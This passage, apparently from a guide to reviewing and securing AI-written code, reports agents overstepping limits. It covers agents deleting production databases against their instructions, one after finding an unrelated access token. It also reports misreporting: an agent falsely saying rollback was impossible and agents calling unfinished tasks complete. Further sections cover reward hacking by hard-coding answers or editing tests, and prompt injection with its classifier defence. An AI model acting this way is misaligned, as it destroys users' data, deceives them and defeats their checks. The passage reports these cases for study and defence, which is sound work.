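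The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, as the blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes.

A similar deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live database and its backups. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. According to Botcrawl, a security news site, the agent had searched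 files unrelated to its task and found an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider.

A single request deleted the database and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. The account of what the agent did comes mainly from the founder, Jer Crane, but Railway's response supports the central facts.

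Both companies had prohibited the damage only in text that the model read. Replit's agent could still reach the live database during development, and the token at PocketOS allowed far more than the task required. A permission prompt might not have saved PocketOS, because the developer would have had to recognise which volume the request would delete. In both cases, the data could be restored because a copy survived. But among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss or an irreversible leak.

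### Prompt injection

The agents in these two cases were trying to do their users' work, unlike an agent misled by prompt injection. Prompt injection works because a language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page, bug report or file as text, and can't reliably tell which instructions come from the user. Zhong and colleagues found prompt injection among the causes in 21 of their 290 reports. Such attacks can make an agent leak passwords or give the attacker lasting access to the machine.

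Telling the agent to ignore hidden instructions is not enough, because that only adds more text to the model's input. Claude Code's auto mode adds two checks. A scanner checks what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attack. A classifier then evaluates the agent's action without seeing what the agent read, so hidden text that has misled the agent can't directly mislead the classifier. If the agent tries to send a password file to an unknown website, the classifier can block it because the user never asked for that. Users can get further protection by running the agent in a sandbox that allows connections only to approved addresses, and by keeping passwords where the agent can't read them.

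In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under the equivalent mode in OpenAI's Codex. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks and the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode added. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model. An attacker who could study the current models and adapt to their defences might succeed more often.

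### Bounded, observable and reversible

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. In 66% of the 175 usable answers, developers asked for more reliable work. One developer wanted autonomy that was "bounded, observable and reversible", and the researchers used those words to sort the other requests. In 59% of the answers, developers asked for at least one of these three qualities.

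Bounded work (34%) means the agent stays within limits on what it can access, change or delete. Salerno and colleagues found that 56% of their respondents wanted finer controls of this kind. Refusing individual actions doesn't always set a clear limit. One of their interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still complying with the refusals. A prompt could let users choose between "don't do it this way" and "don't do this at all".

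Observable work (35%) means that developers can see what the agent does and why. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% wanted a lasting record of the agent's actions. But 42% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information, so a longer record will not help much unless the important actions are easy to find.

Developers asked for reversible work less often (19%), although it offers some protection when every other check fails. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent undo its own commands. Agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in eight of 11 tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions for the user. An agent still needs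 the user's permission to read a password, because undoing a command can't make a leaked password secret again. YoloFS also couldn't recall 400 emails to the clinic's patients.

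## Reading and testing the code an agent wrote

Reviewers can save effort by doing the quickest checks first. If a change does the wrong thing or touches the wrong files, they can send it back to the agent before anyone reads it line by line.

Suppose the clinic next asks for a late-cancellation fee. Patients who cancel less than 24 hours before an appointment should pay half its price, up to £40. The agent submits a pull request with the new code and three new tests, all of which pass.

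### The steps of a careful review

1. Compare the change with the request. The reviewer lists what the clinic asked for (the 24-hour limit, half the price, the £40 maximum) and looks for each item in the change. This catches missing parts, which the agent's own summary may not mention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often reported a task as complete when parts of it were missing or broken.
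2. Check the scope. The list of changed files shows whether the agent also altered the login page or added a new library. This catches unrequested changes, as well as changes so large that the agent should split them up before anyone tries to read them.
3. Read the diff. Careful reading catches errors of logic, such as charging patients who give more than 24 hours' notice instead of less. It also catches needless complexity, such as a second function for looking up prices when the project already has one.
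4. Follow the risky paths. A diff leaves out most of the unchanged code that the new lines depend on. For anything that involves money, personal data or deletion, the reviewer therefore traces what happens before and after the new lines run. Where does the price come from? What happens if a patient presses "cancel" twice? This catches mismatches between new code and old, including many security flaws.
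5. Run the program. The reviewer books an appointment, cancels it and looks at the result. This catches problems that are hard to see in the code, such as a confirmation page that still promises free cancellation.
6. Judge the tests. A test is useful only if it would fail when the code is wrong. The reviewer looks for tests that check almost nothing, tests that the agent removed or weakened, and expected answers that the agent got by running its own code.

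An agent can get its tests wrong too, though reviewers may be tempted to treat them as evidence about the code and not check them. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the session records of a project written entirely by Claude. In 15 of 105 rounds of code-writing, Claude introduced an error that it or someone else corrected before the commit. Eight of these errors were in the tests and four were in the code itself. In the other three, Claude changed the code correctly but failed to update the tests. The count covers one project and leaves out any errors that nobody noticed.

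### A wrong fee that passes its tests

The central line of the agent's change might be `fee = min(price / 2, 40)`, which means "half the price or 40, whichever is smaller". The agent has assumed that prices are in pounds, but the clinic's database stores them in pence, so the line is wrong even though it appears to match the request exactly. The database records a £60 appointment as 6,000, so the code compares 3,000 with 40 and charges the patient 40 pence.

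The agent's tests don't reveal the mistake because the agent wrote them with the same assumption:

| Appointment and notice given | Agent's test | What happens in the clinic's system | Correct fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60, 2 hours | Price 60 gives fee 30: pass | Price 6,000 gives fee 40, or £0.40 | £30.00 |
| £100, 2 hours | Price 100 gives fee 40: pass | Price 10,000 gives fee 40, or £0.40 | £40.00 |
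| £60, 30 hours | Price 60 gives fee 0: pass | Price 6,000 gives fee 0 | £0.00 |

Tracing the price back to the database would reveal the mistake, and so would cancelling a real booking. More tests of this kind would not help, because the agent would write all of them in pounds. Reading the diff would probably not help either, unless the reviewer remembered how the database stores prices.

An acceptance test, which checks the finished software against what the customer asked for, is a more dependable way to catch the mistake. Before the agent starts, the developer could write: "Book a £60 appointment on the booking page, cancel it two hours beforehand, and check that the invoice is for £30.00." With the agent's code, the invoice is for £0.40, so the test fails.

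This test works because it doesn't depend on how the software stores a price. It enters the £60 through the real booking page and takes the £30 from the clinic's policy. If the developer had written the test after reading the agent's code, they might have copied its format and passed the number 60 straight to the new function. The choice of cases also matters, because an acceptance test with 30 hours' notice would pass despite the error. The developer can misunderstand the policy too, so it helps to show the examples to someone at the clinic.

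Reading can fail to reveal a bug when the code looks reasonable. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude reviewed five Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude always caught three of the bugs, which had left signs in the code. But one function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values, and in all five reviews of it, Claude raised a different concern and declared the code correct. A human reviewer who didn't know which method the business uses would have the same difficulty.

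### When passing tests are good evidence

The fee error was an accident, but agents also sometimes make tests pass without doing the task. This is a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying a check in a way that defeats its purpose. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives agents programming problems on which they can easily cheat, either by writing the expected answers into the code or by editing the test files. In the clinic's code, the first kind of cheating could be a line that returns 30 whenever the price is 60.

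How often this happens depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the other extreme, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

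These rates cover more than cheating on software tests, because the benchmark also counts agents that cross a boundary or reach a goal in a way that undermines it. In one example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, a developer who delegates 20 tasks a week for 50 weeks would meet about eight cases of cheating a year, if their work gave the agent as many opportunities to cheat as the benchmark does.

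An agent's instructions and setting may also affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. A developer who tells an agent only to "make the tests pass" gives it a similar goal.

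Few user complaints about AI agents involve test tampering. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, and an AI classifier labeled only 45 of them as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and users can't report tampering they haven't noticed.

A developer can do several things to make a passing test more trustworthy:

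- Take the expected result from the request or the customer, not from the agent's code.
- Have continuous integration restore the original acceptance tests before running them, in case the agent has edited them.
- Run the tests on the old software first. The £30 test should fail there, because the old software charges no fee. If it passes, it isn't testing the new feature.
- Break the new code on purpose and run the tests again. If the reviewer changes the 24-hour limit to 48 and every test still passes, none of them checks the limit.

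Tests that the agent can't see are useful for checking whether the code's result is right, regardless of how the agent arrived at it. A hidden acceptance test would catch the clinic's 40-pence fee, for example. Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added very little to the detection of cheating, whereas an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases.

### How well people notice defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an agent's code is wrong. In the study, 36 participants worked on Python tasks with a coding agent while researchers recorded their clicks, typing, gaze and heart activity. Each participant worked under three conditions, in which the agent produced correct code, code with a defect that the automatic checks missed, or code that visibly failed those checks.

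Participants easily identified the faulty code when the checks failed but often missed the defect when the checks passed, and many of those who missed it were highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. A few had such evidence but misinterpreted it.

Interviews with 12 regular AI users before the experiment suggest a reason. One interviewee examined the AI's work at first but stopped after it had done well for a while. Another looked at little of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". If people look closely only when something fails, a passing test can remove their reason to look. Acceptance tests would then both expose hidden defects and give people a reason to look closely.

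*SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real sessions with coding agents, found that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that users typically catch errors only when they inspect the output.

The planted defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were chosen to escape the checks, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such defects occur. It also doesn't show that people review an agent's code worse than a colleague's. Reviewers missed many bugs before agents existed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of code reviews missed bugs in changes that reviewers approved. AI reviewers may catch some of what people miss, since the best one in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the change into the shared code.

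Finding a defect is also a different skill from fixing one. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) analysed 2,636 sessions in which students worked with AI-written code, some of it with planted bugs. The students received feedback alongside the bugs, so the study is better evidence of how they fix a known problem than of whether they would have noticed it.

### The effort of checking

Checking code takes effort even when it goes well. According to the CHI 2026 map's review, *When Help Hurts* (Guangrui Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people on three Python tasks and compared working without AI with three kinds of assistance: inline suggestions, a chat window and a structured request form. All three used the same language model, so differences between them came from the tools' design.

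With AI, participants finished faster, wrote more correct code and reported a lower workload. The researchers also built an index of "verification load" from signs that someone was checking or repairing code, such as failed runs, repeated rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. Stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and verification load explained part of the increase. The tasks were short, and the tools were assistants rather than agents. Someone who reviews agents' changes all day has more to check but may also get better at it.

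The results were less favourable when the task was to understand existing code. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased the mental workload of reading code, whatever its length. The paper's explanation is that readers still had to understand the code and also had to compare the AI's answers with their own understanding. Participants who knew the programming language well were more efficient without AI, but their experience did not significantly reduce the added workload of using it. The same may apply to a reviewer who asks an agent to explain its diff.

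These findings fit what developers told Wu and colleagues in August and September 2026. Most (83%) said agents reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written.

### What developers check in practice

Wu and colleagues also asked the 203 developers how they review an agent's code:

| Practice | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
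| Inspect diffs | 56% |
| Try to understand the approach behind the changes | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests or continuous integration | 38% |
| Rely on another developer | 21% |
| Rely on another AI tool | 12% |

So developers relied more on their own reading than on tests, although 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents write. About half said it was hard to review large changes (55%) or to spot problems in plausible-looking code (51%).

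Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Such approvals were somewhat more common among those who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work, though the survey can't show whether the strain leads to the approvals. The survey also found that 46% worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

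Only 7% of developers said they review pull requests with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as others, and 57% pay more attention to whether the change is unnecessarily large or complex. Half require an extra human review for high-risk changes, which is a reasonable use of limited attention if the team can tell which changes those are. Even a small change can be high-risk. Changing the clinic's fee takes one line of code, for example, but it affects what every patient who cancels late has to pay.

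### How often people review agents' pull requests

Public repositories contain records of reviews that don't depend on developers' own accounts. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. The data came from AIDev, a dataset other researchers introduced in 2025, so the results may not describe current practice. They then examined projects with pull requests from both agents and people. The percentages below are shares of all pull requests in each group.

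| | By agents, all projects | By agents, projects with both | By people, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Some human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests, whether an agent or a person had written them (second and third columns). The low overall rate for agents' work in the first column therefore seems to have more to do with which projects the agents were working on. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, which could hide a difference in how often people review agents' and people's pull requests.

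In those reviews, 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on pull requests written by people. Someone may tell an agent to fix something after reading the code carefully, or only in reaction to an error message. The remaining comments don't all reflect careful reading either, since they include brief ones such as "looks good to me".

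*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests by agents, or 22%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Agents' changes may often be accepted without comment but take more discussion when someone does comment.

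Review records don't prove whether anyone read a change. A maintainer can read it and accept it without commenting, or approve it without reading it. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology start-up, describes agents that act through people's accounts, which makes it hard to tell from the record who did what. An approval can also refer to an earlier version of the code. GitHub can cancel approvals automatically when the code changes, but only on the parts of a repository where the team has set up that protection.

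## What more code does to review time and finished work

Agents let developers submit more changes, but a person or another AI system still has to check them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said developers were opening at least 25% more pull requests than before they had AI coding tools. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

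CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe human reviewers can't keep up. Records of developers' work are better evidence, and they also show review slowing down.

### Firms before and after adopting agents

The largest set of such records comes from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) combines Jellyfish's data on code, tasks, calendars and AI use. The paper's 14 November 2026 revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

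Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted agents at different times, using what economists call a staggered difference-in-differences design. Comparing firms that use agents with firms that don't would be misleading, because early adopters may have been growing faster anyway. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another in September. Between those months, pull requests rise by 40% at the first firm and 5% at the second. The second firm shows roughly what would have happened without agents, so the estimated effect is about 35 percentage points.

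The method assumes that, without agents, the firms would have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because adoption dates depend partly on how long legal approval, security checks and trials take. The assumption would fail if firms tended to make another change when they adopted agents, such as setting a new productivity target.

Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the main results of the November revision:

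| Measure | Change after a firm adopts agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Reported bugs per developer | No significant change |

An issue is a task in the firm's tracking system, and it counts as resolved once the code is in live use. Finished work therefore grew much less than the number of changes. Counting issues could miss some of the growth if issues had become larger, but in the August version of the paper, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each issue would take an engineer and found no sign that these times had increased.

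The estimates are still changing. The August version, with data to March 2026, put the rise in pull requests at 23% and ruled out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues. The November estimate for resolved issues is above 12%. Agents may have become more useful over the summer, but the set of firms also changed.

Chen and Stratton also built a model of how firms produce software. They estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. In their simulation, output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. A five-year forecast deserves little weight when tools change within months, but the gap between the two figures shows how much the model's results depend on the speed of review.

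### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a steeper drop between code and finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately.

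The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These effects are much larger than Chen and Stratton's partly because they apply to individuals who adopted the tools, while a firm that adopts agents still has engineers who hardly use them. Results also vary with the setting. In an early-2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced developers were 19% slower with AI.

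Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, one can't replace the other at all, just as a second steering wheel adds nothing to a car. At very high values, the two are almost interchangeable. A value of 0.25 means extra code is a poor substitute for the human work of checking, combining and releasing it.

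A small calculation shows how strong this limit is. Let C be the amount of code and H the amount of human work, both starting at 1, and suppose that they matter equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is:

output = ((C⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

If H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code raises it by more. The equal weighting is only an illustration, but any elasticity below 1 limits output in this way.

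The study infers the human bottleneck from the shrinking gains and does not observe reviewers directly. Some of the drop may have other causes. A project that publishes one release a month will have 12 a year however much code goes into each, and a 17-fold increase in lines of code may include a lot that nobody needed.

Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications had generally risen since mid-2025, but their total use in their first three months had not risen on any of the four sites. Either many of the additional applications are poor, or people need longer to find them. Neither dataset covers software that companies build for internal use, which Chen and Stratton's records from firms are more likely to include.

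### A queue with one reviewer

Review time can grow much faster than the number of changes. Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of 10 changes a day, and changes arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from submission to the end of review, in working days, is 1 divided by the reviewer's spare capacity:

average time = 1 / (changes handled per day − changes arriving per day)

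| Arrivals per day | Spare capacity | Average time | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | A third of a day | 2.3 |
| 8 | 2 | Half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | One day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | Two days | 19 |

When arrivals rise from 7 to 9.5, the reviewer can still handle all of them, but spare capacity falls to a sixth of what it was. The reviewer then takes much longer to catch up when several changes arrive together or one takes unusually long. The average time a change spends waiting and being reviewed becomes six times as long.

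The rise from 7 to 9.5 is 35.7%, the same as the increase in pull requests that Chen and Stratton measured. But they found that time to approval rose by 56%, not by 500%. The simple model leaves out several things that keep delays down:

- Reviewers may start with more time to spare. If arrivals start at 5 a day and rise by the same 35.7%, the average time grows by 56%.
- Firms can move people to review. Going back to 7 arrivals a day, a rise in capacity from 10 to 11.4 would be enough to limit the growth in time to 56%.
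- Reviewers can share a queue. With five reviewers and five times as many changes, the average rises from an eighth of a day to just under half a day, so it becomes 3.6 times as long instead of six.
- Some changes skip human review, so they don't join the queue.

Either of the first two items would produce the observed delay, so we can't tell from the delay alone which one happened. Sharing reviews also has limits, because people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews in Chen and Stratton's data, and a firm can't quickly hire more people with that knowledge.

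The model also assumes that each change takes as long to review as before. If larger changes made reviews 10% longer, the reviewer could handle 9.1 a day. With 9.5 arriving each day, the queue would keep growing until someone added reviewers, limited submissions or let changes through with less checking.

### Less review or stricter review

Some people think that under this pressure review becomes a formality, with quick approvals and few comments. Others think it becomes slower and stricter because reviewers find more to object to.

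Early evidence suggested that review of agents' code was a formality. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that projects on GitHub closed pull requests from OpenAI's Codex about ten times faster than those from people, which raised doubts about how closely anyone had read them. Data from the firms in Chen and Stratton's study support the opposite view. Approval took longer, comments per change rose, and the study's August version found that a larger share of changes needed revision. Woodruff had written that most teams rubber-stamp changes, but withdrew the claim after reading the November revision.

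In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. Monthly volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

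| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while the number of changes they commented on stayed at about three a month. Most of the extra reviews were therefore of the lightest kind, though approving a change without comment doesn't prove the reviewer was careless.

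Changes that received written comments took longer to merge after volume rose. Before the rise, one in ten of them took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all changes together, the threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them were bypassing detailed human review, so the overall figure can improve while reviewed changes are still slow.

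This also helps explain why there is evidence for both views. A change merged without approval has no time to approval, so it can't lower the average. The longer delays Chen and Stratton found are good evidence about the changes people reviewed, but weaker evidence about how many changes they stopped reviewing. According to Woodruff, people still did most of the reviewing at those firms, so the company that He and colleagues studied may have gone further than most. It paid for unlimited AI use and had set a public target for merged changes.

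Figures from Faros AI, another seller of engineering analytics, show the same mixture. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) quotes the company's comparison of periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, and pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. If the second figure is a count and not a share, it may only reflect a larger total number of pull requests.

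If a team's reviews get shorter after it adopts agents, the agents may not be the cause. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 public repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, though some of this comparison group may have used AI without leaving a trace in the repository.

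### Code quality after the first months

Neither of the two company studies found a sudden drop in quality. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in reported bugs, although their data do not include outages. The study by He and colleagues found that the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

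The researchers also estimated that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. This result is less reassuring than the others because the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing up old defects or repairing new ones.

Bug counts and reversals also miss damage that builds up slowly. Suppose an agent adds a second price-lookup function to the clinic's booking system, and both functions work. Nobody reports a bug or reverses the change. A year later, the clinic starts charging different prices at weekends, and a developer updates only one of the two functions. The duplicate has then led to a bug long after its review, through a change that may have a different author.

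He and colleagues summarise several studies of how AI-written code affects later maintenance. Open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor sped up development in the short term, but their code became more complex over time. Other studies found that AI-generated code introduced technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder, and that developers rewrote or removed agents' code more often than human-written code. However, a controlled experiment found no disadvantage when developers later extended code that others had written with an AI assistant. AI-written code is therefore not always harder to maintain, but the experiment can't show what happens when a project accepts thousands of AI-written changes.

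Another study in their summary found that AI-assisted output concentrated maintenance on a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. These reviewers are often the people who know the code well enough to review the next change, so the time they spend repairing old code leaves less for review.

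## Checking agent-written code for security flaws

Code can do everything its user asked for and still let a stranger read the database. Ordinary tests check that software does what it should, but security also depends on what the software blocks, which people often leave out of their requests. For example, a developer might ask an agent to "let patients see their appointments online" without saying who must not see them.

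### What each kind of check finds

The first step is to decide what needs protecting and from whom. At the clinic, patients may see their own appointments, receptionists may see everyone's, and only doctors may read medical notes. These rules come from the clinic, so neither an agent nor a scanner can reliably work them out from the code, and writing them down won't help against a threat nobody thought of.

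The next check, static analysis, uses a program to search the code for dangerous patterns without running it. It is quick enough to use on every change, and it works well for flaws that show up in a few lines, such as SQL injection, in which the software pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command and so lets the visitor rewrite the command. Static analysis is weaker when safety depends on code elsewhere, and it raises false alarms. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) searched thousands of pull requests for risky patterns. An early version of one pattern also matched harmless lines that load other files, which inflated the count for that type of flaw about 150-fold.

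Two narrower scans look for leaked secrets and unsafe dependencies. A secret scan searches for text that looks like a password or access key, so it can miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. A dependency scan compares the project's libraries with a list of known vulnerabilities, so it can't find a flaw that nobody has reported. Language models sometimes invent library names, and an attacker can publish a malicious library under one of those names. Someone should therefore confirm that any library an agent adds is the intended one.

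Other tools attack a running copy of the software, for instance by typing database commands into its forms. They can find flaws that arise only when several parts work together. They miss flaws on pages they don't reach, and they usually can't detect when a page shows a user someone else's data.

A person still has to read the code that controls access and handles personal data. This is the slowest check, and people miss flaws too, so it makes sense to save it for code where the other checks are weakest.

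### A patient who can read other patients' appointments

Suppose the agent builds the clinic's new page, and each appointment has its own address, such as `/appointments/1042`. The central lines are:

```
require_login()
appointment = db.get(Appointment, appointment_id)
show(appointment)
```

The first line blocks anyone who isn't logged in. The second fetches the appointment whose number is in the address, and the third displays it. No line checks whose appointment it is. Ben can log in, open his own appointment at 1042, change the number to 1041 and read the reason for Anna's visit. If the clinic has 30,000 appointments, a script that opens ten pages a second could copy them all in 50 minutes.

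| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tests | Pass | Ben can open his own appointment, and a visitor who isn't logged in can't |
| Static analysis | No warning | The database call is safe, and the tool doesn't know who may see what |
| Secret and dependency scans | No warning | The change contains no password and no new library |
| Automated attack from one account | No warning | Anna's appointment looks like any other page |
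| Test with two accounts | Fails | Ben can open Anna's appointment |
| Reading the code against the clinic's rules | Finds the flaw | Nothing compares the patient with the person logged in |

This flaw is a form of broken access control, which OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has ranked as the top risk for web applications since 2021. The fix is short, but it has to follow the clinic's rules. If the fix only lets people open their own appointments, receptionists can't do their jobs. The same check has to protect every other way to reach the data, such as the page that cancels an appointment or a button that downloads it.

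Static analysis becomes more useful once the team has a function that applies the rules. The team can then configure the scanner to flag any code that loads an appointment without calling that function, though the scanner still can't check whether the function itself is right.

### Apps that exposed their users' data

Broken access control has affected many apps built with AI. In May 2025, a Replit employee reported scanning 1,645 web apps made with Lovable, a service that builds software from written requests. According to Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck*, 170 of them (10.3%) let anyone see their users' information, including names and email addresses.

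Palmer (2025) explains in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that Lovable's apps run mostly in the visitor's browser and store their data with outside services. An attacker can bypass the app's pages and send requests straight to the database. The data's safety then depends on the database's row-level security, a set of rules about who may read or change each record. In many Lovable apps, those rules were missing or too weak, so an attacker could reach the data without an account.

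Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity in its vulnerability catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. But Lovable sells to people with no technical training, many of whom have probably never heard of row-level security.

Replit competes with Lovable, so its employee had a reason to look for problems in Lovable's apps. The scan covered apps that Lovable featured on its own site, not a random sample. Nobody scanned a matching set of apps written by people, so the 10.3% figure can't show that AI made these apps less safe than hand-written ones.

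Later cases suggest that the problem continued after the publicity and wasn't limited to Lovable. In February 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in a single educational app that Lovable featured. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the app's access check was reversed, so it blocked logged-in users and gave everyone else full access. It exposed 18,697 user records. A scanner that only looked for a missing check would have passed this code, but anyone who tried to log in would have noticed that something was wrong.

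In May 2026, the security company RedAccess found more than 5,000 apps built with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify that exposed sensitive data (OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026)).

### How often agents write insecure code

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed test of current agents. It uses 150 real vulnerabilities. For each one, the researchers removed the vulnerable code from the project and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. They did this at three sizes (a function, a whole file, and a larger part of the project), for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether the original attack still succeeded.

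The six models produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Their code was both working and secure far less often, in 25.1% of tasks for Claude Fable 5 and 16.4% to 24.7% for the others. In one task, Kimi K3 wrote a tool for importing data, along with 33 checks. The tool passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read an uploaded file in a way that would let an attacker choose what kinds of object the program created. Two other models read the same file more safely.

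Results varied greatly with the type of flaw:

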